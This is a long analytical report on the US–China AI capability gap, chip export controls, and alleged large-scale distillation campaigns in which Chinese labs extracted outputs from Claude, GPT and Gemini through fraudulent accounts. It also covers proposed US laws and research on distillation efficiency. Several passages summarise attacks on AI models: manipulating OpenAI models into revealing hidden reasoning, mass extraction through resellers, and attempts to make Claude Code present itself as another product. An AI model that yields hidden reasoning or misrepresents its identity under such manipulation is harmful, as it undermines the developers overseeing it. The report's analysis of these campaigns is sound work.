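If the frontier has kept rising by 14 points a year, it stood at about 169 on the ECI in early December. A Chinese model five months behind would score about 163, almost six points above K3. K3.1 Pro may have come close to that score, but its sudo L7 result is a reason to doubt it. Chinese models are probably still some months behind in general capability, but much closer on common coding tasks.

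### Tests that developers can't prepare for

Developers can train a model on material that resembles well-known benchmarks, or on the questions themselves if these have leaked onto the web. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do more of this, so benchmarks may understate how far their models trail, and private tests are a useful check.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, estimates capability with a simplified version of the Epoch Capabilities Index's method. Tasks differ in difficulty but share the same slope, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with capability. In May, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. These scores imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

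On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 Pro looked about as good as US models from two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro's ECI score, just below GPT-5's, supports CAISI's finding. But V4 Pro wasn't the best Chinese model on the ECI at the time, so eight months may overstate how far China trails.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before it. PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, revealed a much larger gap than some of the public tests:

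| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025, mathematics (public) | 98% | 96% | 96% | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond, science (public) | 91% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, coding (public) | 75% | 74% | 87% | 81% |
| PortBench, coding (private) | 42% | 44% | 61% | 78% |

Tuning isn't the only possible reason. All four models score near the ceiling in mathematics and science, so a real gap wouldn't show up on those tests even if nobody had tuned for them. The two coding tests are more informative, because GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public one and 36 on the private one. But the private test, PortBench, may just be harder. CAISI also belongs to the department that administers the chip controls, though it chose its benchmarks for the V4 Pro evaluation before seeing the results.

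On one private test of realistic office tasks, K3 was second only to Fable 5, with a rating of 1,543 to Fable 5's 1,574, according to Artificial Analysis. Because the test is private, benchmark tuning can't easily account for that result.

Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, tested whether models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The strongest US models gained full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 cases, while K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models did so six and seven times.

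That gap may be closing too. Willison recounts that by late September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was taking control of programs in 4 percent of trials on an internal Anthropic test, compared with 6 percent for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 had never succeeded. Mythos Preview was less than six months old, so the lag on this test was short, although at such low success rates a few trials make a large difference.

METR estimates the length of task that an AI model has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. It found that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 were about as good as frontier models from late 2024, a lag of roughly half a year or a little more. METR doesn't test every release, and its results provide little evidence about the Chinese models of 2026. In a forum post, louismegatron noted that as of spring 2026, the results for METR's newer set of tasks included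 no Chinese models.

### Unreleased models, cost and breadth of knowledge

Comparisons of public models leave out models that companies use only internally. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, but its employees had been using a version since February 24. scaling01 puts the model at about 161 on the ECI, well above K3. Counting from February 24, the United States had passed K3's level at least 4.7 months before K3's release, rather than 4.4. The difference is small, but the American lead at any given moment could be much larger than a comparison of public models shows.

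Government policy also affects which models the public can compare. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government made Anthropic temporarily withdraw Fable 5 and initially told OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Longer safety testing may delay US releases by another month, scaling01 estimates. Chinese labs also have unreleased models, so using internal dates for only US models would exaggerate the gap.

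Cost complicates the comparison because a model can often improve its score by reasoning for longer, which costs more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 and half as much as Opus 4.8. On the private office tasks, though, K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took almost an hour per task, so a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low cost per task.

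A cheaper model can also try more than once. If it solves a task with probability p and each attempt is independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 40 percent chance becomes 64 percent with two attempts. louismegatron calculated that some Chinese models could match contemporary US ones this way and still cost less. The calculation overestimates the benefit of retrying, because a model that fails because it lacks some ability will probably fail again, and someone has to recognize which attempt succeeded. Retrying works best for tasks with an automatic check, such as passing a program's tests.

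Benchmarks also measure breadth of knowledge poorly. Willison reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored only one point below GLM-5.2 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index in August. GLM-5.2 has 28 times as many parameters, and the DeepSeek model has about 63 times as many. The smaller model almost certainly can't store as many facts, so obscure knowledge must count for little in the index. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks for K3 included none for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or very long documents, as scaling01 notes. These omissions matter because Washington justified the export controls partly by the danger of weapons.

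### What the gap implies about the controls

Critics infer from a small gap that the controls failed, but that depends on how far behind Chinese labs would have been anyway, which nobody can observe:

effect of the controls = actual lag − lag without the controls

The controls could explain all five months of K3's lag, if Chinese labs would have been level with American ones in a free market, or none of it, if they would have been five months behind anyway. By the simple lag model above, halving a lab's compute sets it back about four months, so a gap as small as K3's is possible even if the controls took away half of a lab's chips.

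The historical record can't show how large the gap would be without export controls. The ECI data begin in January 2023, three months after the first chip rule, so they include no period without controls for comparison. The largest lag, 14 months, built up partly while Chinese companies could still legally buy A800s and H800s, and was probably due more to OpenAI's head start with GPT-4 than to any shortage of chips. The lag grew in late 2025 after the rules had become much tighter, but also after a series of strong releases by OpenAI and Google.

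Companies with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips are a rough comparison group. In August 2026, Epoch AI scored xAI's Grok 4.6 at 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at 155.2, both slightly below Moonshot's K3. Mistral Medium 3.5, from the leading French developer, scored 142.5 in April, about the same as OpenAI's o1 from 16 months earlier. That is a large gap, even for a mid-sized model. Plentiful chips don't guarantee a frontier model, and Moonshot may have done well because its researchers are unusually good, but more chips might still have helped them.

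A capability score also leaves out how many copies of a model a country can run. About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China. If both countries had equally good and efficient models, and used the same share of their chips to run them, the United States could run about seven agents for every Chinese one. For software development, cyber operations or AI research, this difference in numbers could matter more than a few months' difference in model quality.

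Publishing a model's weights partly gets around this limit, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips. When Moonshot published K3's weights, seven companies were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, according to Willison. But those companies' chips don't help Moonshot with its next experiments.

Even if K3 did prove that past controls had failed, it wouldn't follow that Washington should sell China more chips. Mowshowitz argues in *On Kimi K3* that more compute would let Chinese companies run their models more widely and build better ones, whether or not past restrictions worked. Critics can still reply that restrictions cost American chip companies money and encourage Huawei.

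Defenders of the controls are wrong to treat the remaining gap as proof that the policy works, because Chinese labs also have less money, and Beijing's refusal to admit H200s causes some of their current chip shortage. Private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a 23-fold difference, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Those figures exclude state funding, but with a difference that large, Chinese labs might well have trailed by several months even if Nvidia had been free to sell them any of its chips.

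## What companies and governments report about extraction campaigns

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered.

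Most of the public evidence comes from American AI companies' records. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can see every question and answer, and usually something about who sent the question, but not what the customer does with the answers. These records are therefore much better evidence that Chinese labs collected outputs than that the outputs improved their models.

### Anthropic's account of three labs

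In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Lab | Exchanges | What it sought | Main basis for naming the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable answers | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
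| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Request metadata is the information sent with a prompt, apart from its text. Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people active on their own services. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions.

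Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The labs got access through resellers, which hold large numbers of accounts and forward their customers' requests to American models. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

The prompts looked harmless individually. Anthropic gives the example of a request for a careful, fully reasoned data analysis, which any business might send. The request became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

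DeepSeek sent the fewest requests, but they are the most revealing. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete, which produces worked examples for a student model. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which can supply the scores for reinforcement learning. And it asked for replacement answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders that would get past Chinese censors, and few ordinary customers need such answers in bulk.

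Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This fits a company that wants the best available training data, but programmers who use Claude for their daily work also switch quickly when a better version appears. NSA, CISA and FBI have since said that MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code for its own software development. Some of the 13 million exchanges may therefore have been MiniMax's engineers getting help with their code, which isn't distillation, though Anthropic's regional restrictions also forbid it.

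### Alibaba and the running total

Anthropic then made a larger accusation in a June 10, 2026, letter to two US senators. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. It called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that the senators, Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, were about to attend a hearing on AI.

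The campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days. Across 25,000 accounts, that is only about 26 a day each, no more than a busy office worker might send. Use varied a lot around that average, but the low figure helps explain how such a large campaign could last six weeks.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to protect its lead, puts the total for all four companies at "at least 44.8 million" exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. It also notes that the separate company figures add up to 45.35 million. The totals differ because Anthropic rounded its figure for the first three labs down to "over 16 million", while its minimums for those labs add up to 16.55 million.

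SCSP warns that nobody outside Anthropic has verified any of these counts. The counts also cover different periods, so they don't show that Alibaba extracted data twice as fast as MiniMax.

### What OpenAI and Google found

Other American companies describe similar behavior but give fewer figures. OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating DeepSeek shortly after R1 came out in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American models through third-party services that hid where requests came from, according to TechInformed. It made the accusation in a memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on February 12, 2026. OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, Just Security reports.

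Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests, which tried to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning. That is less than one percent of the exchanges Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, so its case is weak evidence about Chinese labs in particular.

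OpenAI described a more ambitious campaign on September 30, 2026. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI hides that reasoning from users because it would make unusually good training data. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that people manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing the hidden reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into its stored conversations.

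OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. OpenAI first saw the campaign in the first week of July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Unless the campaign began well before OpenAI noticed it, Moonshot would have had about two weeks at most to use the material in K3. The material could have been much more useful for K3.1 Pro, which came out in October.

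### The US agencies' advisory

The US government also made the accusation in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote in a memo that foreign groups were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract abilities from American models, according to ASIS International.

The joint advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI followed in September. It accuses the four companies that Anthropic had named, plus Z.ai and the Shanghai developer StepFun. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also list which American models each company used and, in most cases, what for. For instance, they say that Moonshot used GPT-4o's outputs to train Kimi K2, and that StepFun used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve its Step 4 model's coding.

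These lists are the only part of the advisory that outsiders can check, because the release dates of the models are public. Ten of the twelve models listed for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are easy to date:

| Period | DeepSeek's releases | American models on the list that came out in this period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to January 2025 | V3, R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| February to May 2025 | Updates of V3 and R1 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4 |
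| July to September 2025 | V3.1 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The other two are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI never released models with exactly those names, so the agencies may mean GPT-4o mini (2024) or the small versions of GPT-4.1 (April 2025).

Only two or three of the twelve models could have contributed to the original V3 and R1. Later updates to V3 and R1 could explain the models from spring 2025, but the last four are harder to explain. The agencies date DeepSeek's extraction to "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29. DeepSeek last updated R1 in May. Sonnet 4.5's outputs could have gone into V3.2, which DeepSeek released that December, but that requires reading the agencies' dates loosely and counting V3.2 as V3.

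MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies say the company used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. A later version, M2.1, would fit the dates. The dates for StepFun and Z.ai don't have this problem.

The agencies may have compiled the lists from records of which models each company's staff had used, then assumed that all of this use was for training. That would explain stray entries such as GPT-3, a 2020 model that would have been of little use for training Moonshot's models in 2025. If so, the advisory is fair evidence that the companies had access to these models, but poor evidence about what any particular Chinese model was trained on.

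The advisory also can't count as independent confirmation of Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports, because the agencies don't separate what they learned themselves from what the companies told them. The agencies do have their own sources, and some details in the advisory, such as MiniMax's attempts to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product, don't appear in Anthropic's February post.

### How far the evidence goes

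No American company has published the requests, account records or network data behind its accusations. Withholding them is reasonable, since they contain private information and would show the accused labs how they were caught. But outsiders have to trust attributions made by companies that compete with the accused.

Anthropic also has a policy interest. Its February post used the campaigns to argue for export controls. TechInformed reports that Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, suggested one reason to go public then was to build a case against letting Chinese companies acquire more chips.

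But Anthropic also had reasons not to publicize these campaigns. It sells secure AI services, so it gains little by announcing that competitors took tens of millions of answers from it through false accounts, and that it stopped the largest campaign only after six weeks or more. It also made specific claims that would embarrass it if false, such as that it traced accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. Its central claim, that people working for these labs used Claude heavily and against Anthropic's rules, is very likely true.

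The exact counts deserve less confidence. One reason is that, by Anthropic's own description, the resellers' accounts mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic had to decide which requests belonged to the labs, and it doesn't explain how it handled doubtful ones. SCSP also notes that using a reseller doesn't prove that a customer is distilling anything.

An exchange is also a poor unit for comparing campaigns. If DeepSeek asked for the solution to a mathematics problem, a single exchange could supply a complete training example. An agent that repairs a program sends a new request after every step, so one example might take, for illustration, fifty exchanges. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would yield 260,000 examples, not much more than DeepSeek could have got from its 150,000 exchanges. MiniMax and Alibaba both concentrated on agents and coding,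 which must account for some of their lead in exchange counts.

The volume of the Alibaba campaign doesn't support the claim by Piyush Sharma, the head of a company that sells AI security software, that "the goal was clearly replication" (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The agencies' "billions of tokens" over "millions of exchanges" suggest about a thousand tokens per exchange, so all 45 million exchanges would come to about 45 billion tokens. That is 0.3 percent of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2, or 3 percent if the average exchange were ten times as long. Outputs on this scale could improve a model's post-training considerably, but no lab could build a model from them alone.

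More extraction also hasn't clearly led to better models. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax collected nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot and almost ninety times as many as DeepSeek. But in Epoch AI's data, the models that took the lead among Chinese models in 2025 and 2026 came from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Alibaba ran the largest campaign, yet three months after it ended, no Alibaba model had overtaken Moonshot's Kimi K3. These comparisons are crude, because the companies differ in talent and money and each may have taken data from OpenAI or Google that Anthropic couldn't see, but they show that the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much ability a lab gained.

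Anthropic nevertheless claims that the three labs' advances "depend in significant part" on American models. This may be right, but the evidence in its post concerns what the labs asked for, and Anthropic doesn't compare a model trained with the extracted data to one trained without it. SCSP, which is not sympathetic to the Chinese labs, accepts that benchmark scores can't show how much of the gains came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering.

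### What Chinese papers and patents add

The best evidence that doesn't depend on the American companies comes from Chinese researchers. AsiaOne reported in November 2026 that Reuters had reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They describe researchers who use American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems; companies that build software to automate this; and specialist workers who prepare the results for training smaller Chinese models.

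The individual projects are small. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They then refined and scored this material. In 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, used GPT-4o to generate plans for teams of AI agents.

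A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can use it many times. In the Shanghai example, translation turned 5,000 answers into 10,000 training examples. Counts of exchanges can therefore understate, as well as overstate, how much training data a lab ends up with.

Some Chinese military researchers have also trained defense systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This supports Anthropic's warning that extracted abilities can reach the Chinese military, though the papers are weak evidence of how much the systems improved.

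The Reuters reviews show that training on the outputs of American models is common in China and that many researchers see no reason to hide it. They don't confirm the huge campaigns. A company collecting millions of answers through false accounts would be unlikely to describe it in a journal.

Labs may also be able to get outputs from American models without sending any requests, by buying other people's conversations with the models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct extraction. A conversation may have come from a real customer with a real question, so the American company would have nothing unusual to detect. Counts of fraudulent exchanges would not include such data either.

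### The replies from China

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax didn't respond publicly when Anthropic accused them in February, and Alibaba didn't immediately answer questions about the June letter. Moonshot's denial in July covered only K3.

The Chinese government has been more direct. The foreign ministry dismissed the September advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers worldwide, including American ones, use distillation as a neutral technique. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to an article in the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

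In private, Chinese officials were a little more flexible. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting model outputs might in some cases be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting against actual theft, a US official told Reuters. It made no concrete commitments.

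China's general defense of distillation doesn't address the American complaint, which is about unauthorized distillation. The Chinese government is right that the technique is normal, and the advisory also calls it legitimate. Erik Cambria, a computer scientist in Singapore, told CNBC that the line between legitimate use and exploitation "is often blurry".

The charge of a double standard has two parts. First, China's commerce ministry says many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The cases aren't equivalent, because many of those models are open-weight and their developers generally allow others to build on them. The second part is harder to dismiss. Johnson notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and others trained their models largely on other people's writing, mostly without permission or payment, and that many of the writers and publishers are suing. This weakens the companies' moral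 position considerably, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns happened or whether they help Chinese labs get around a shortage of chips.

### Proposed US laws

American companies have few legal means of fighting extraction. The US Copyright Office holds that only works with a human author qualify for copyright, so a lab probably doesn't own the copyright in its model's answers. TechInformed's account suggests that a lab can do little more than sue for breach of its terms of use, and a contract claim against a company in Beijing that signed up under a false name isn't promising. Export law doesn't help much either. Osmonbekov (2026) writes that current controls don't cover unauthorized distillation at scale.

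The most advanced of several proposals in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced on April 15, 2026. It would require the government to assess extraction attacks on closed American models and publish a list of the attackers. It would also authorize the government to sanction the attackers and add them to the Entity List. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, argues that it would close a loophole in the chip controls.

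The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 a week after its introduction, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost about $35 million to carry out through 2031. It has not become law, and in mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, agrees that existing laws are probably too weak but wants changes to the bill so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

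A newer, more modest House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing extraction by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Pat Harrigan, thinks China is deliberately holding back its spending and copying American models for 5 to 10 percent of the cost. But Chinese labs' rush to rent chips abroad suggests that they aren't holding back.

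The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise American companies to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil a lab's training data without alerting it, but a company that wrongly suspected a legitimate paying customer would give that customer worse answers.

Putting Chinese labs on the Entity List might achieve less than supporters hope. The labs already need a license for advanced AI chips wherever they operate, so a listing would mainly affect the other American goods and software they buy. It would not stop a reseller in a third country from passing their questions to American models. The US government would have to act against the resellers too, and would face the same doubt about regulating services that it faces with rented chips.

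## How much computing distillation saves, and how much it needs

Experiments give a better idea of how much the extracted answers improved Chinese models, because researchers can train one model with a teacher and a similar one without. American companies' records can't show that improvement. Some researchers have also published how many chip-hours each stage of training took, which makes it possible to test Anthropic's claim that large-scale extraction "requires access to advanced chips".

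### From copying style to copying reasoning

In 2023 distillation looked like a poor shortcut. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained on the answers of closed ones such as ChatGPT. The open models copied the closed models' style and became better at following instructions, but fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers comparing the answers had trouble noticing the difference. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by pretraining a strong base model (the model before post-training). It also concluded that two groups with equally good base models could easily copy the behavior of each other's models.

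Reasoning models give student models much more to learn from. A chatbot may answer a hard problem in a few lines, while a reasoning model writes out thousands of tokens of work, including its mistakes and corrections. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested how much reasoning ability smaller models could learn from this kind of output. DeepSeek had assembled about 800,000 examples to train R1 itself. Three quarters were worked solutions from an earlier version of R1, which had generated several for each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It then trained six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the same examples.

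| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
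| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

AIME and MATH-500 test competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but did much worse in science and programming, so distillation had given it a narrow skill. Scores on the harder tests also fell quickly as the students got smaller. The Llama student had more than twice as many parameters as the best Qwen student but did no better in mathematics, which suggests the quality of the base model matters as well as its size.

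DeepSeek's paper describes training these students on text in the ordinary way, although Epoch AI says they learned from R1's probabilities for every possible next token. A company selling access to a closed model doesn't normally reveal those probabilities, so the experiment resembles an extraction campaign more closely than Epoch AI's description implies. The main difference is that DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, while a lab that queries OpenAI's models has to trick them into revealing theirs.

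DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of RL with 512 attempts per step, or over 5 million attempts in all. This model scored 47.0 percent on AIME and 55.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 72.6 and 62.1 percent for the distilled model of the same size.

Training the distilled model also took little computing. The 800,000 examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion in total, and each student trained on them two or three times. By the usual formula, that takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student, or between 1,200 and 1,700 H100-hours at 40 percent of peak speed. Renting the chips would cost less than $3,500. DeepSeek spent 147,000 H800-hours on R1's reinforcement learning and on creating the examples, so the student got most of the benefit with about one percent of the chip time.

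That one percent excludes the computing Alibaba had already used to train the base model. DeepSeek reports that its first attempts at pure reinforcement learning, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, consistently failed to improve AIME results, and that it succeeded only after switching to larger base models. It also concluded that going beyond existing abilities "may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning".

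Even the model trained without a teacher may have learned indirectly from other models. DeepSeek says that the web pages used to pretrain V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not add any on purpose. Recent base models have probably all been trained on some AI-written text, so experiments like this one may understate how much today's models benefit from older ones.

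### When a teacher beats more text

The R1 experiment compared distillation with RL, while *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary pretraining. The team, mostly from Apple, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. In this study, the students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next word, which is more informative than the text alone. If a sentence begins "The capital of Australia is", a student in ordinary training learns only that the next word was "Canberra", whereas a distilled student might learn that the teacher gave "Canberra" a probability of 90 percent and "Sydney" 6 percent.

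The team found a formula that predicts the student's pretraining loss:

L_S = L_T + (1 ÷ L_T^c0) × (1 + (L_T ÷ (L_alone × d1))^(1/f1))^(−c1 × f1) × (A ÷ N_S^α + B ÷ D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. L_alone is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N_S is the student's parameter count and D_S is the number of tokens it learns from. The other letters are constants the team fitted to its results. The formula predicted losses to within about 1 percent.

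The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more tokens, so the student's loss approaches the teacher's. A better teacher lowers L_T, the teacher's loss, but also raises the two middle factors, because a weak student imitates a strong teacher less accurately. Beyond a certain point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation saves compute. Simplified slightly, their formula for the total cost is:

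FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

This adds up the compute for training the student, running the teacher, and training the teacher, where N_T is the teacher's parameter count and D_T is the number of tokens it was trained on. If a developer has to train a teacher to produce only one student, ordinary training always gives a better student for the same compute. If the teacher already exists, distillation is more efficient up to a limit that rises with the student's size, but ordinary training catches up given enough compute or text.

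An extraction campaign is unusually favorable for the student's developer because the teacher's training and answers both use someone else's chips. The developer has to supply only the compute in the first term, though it may also pay money for the answers.

These results don't transfer directly to Chinese labs, because their models are far larger and they can collect only text from closed American models. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the formula covers pretraining on existing text. But labs increasingly use on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from feedback on its own attempts. Kimi K3 learned from Moonshot's specialist models this way.

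### Choosing a teacher

The best available model isn't necessarily the best teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested various teacher-student pairs and found that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, a much smaller Qwen model. Training on R1's solutions barely improved a student with 3 billion parameters. Teachers from an unrelated family, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, also often produced worse students, perhaps because their style of reasoning differed from the students' own.

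Results are more predictable when the teacher and student come from the same model family. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a student's error rate was nearly proportional to its teacher's, so halving the errors of a teacher of a given size should roughly halve its student's. When two teachers scored equally well, the smaller one produced the better student.

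A Chinese lab that trains its model on Claude's answers is using a strong teacher from an unrelated model family, and in most cases it sees only the text Claude produces. The lab can partly make up for this by testing several teachers and keeping the answers its own model learns from best.

### Where the several-fold estimate comes from

Epoch AI guesses from three comparisons that distillation cuts the compute a lab needs several-fold. The largest saving was for the R1 students, the smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that without distillation, they would have needed several times the pretraining compute to reach the same GPQA score, and orders of magnitude more to reach the same MATH score. But the saving depends so heavily on the test that neither figure is good evidence about general ability.

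*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data and code are public. Their post-training includes long reasoning examples written by other models. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. An improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, beat Qwen 3 on AIME 2025 (78 to 71 percent) but lost on GPQA (58 to 67 percent) and LiveCodeBench (83 to 90 percent), so Epoch AI is too generous in saying that the largest Olmo 3 model outperformed the best open models of its size. Better data and methods also contributed to the sixfold saving, so Epoch AI rightly treats it as an upper bound on what distillation achieved.

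The third comparison is between OpenAI's "mini" models and the larger models Epoch AI believes they were distilled from. Judging by their speed, the mini models may have several times fewer parameters. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge, because a small model has less room to store it.

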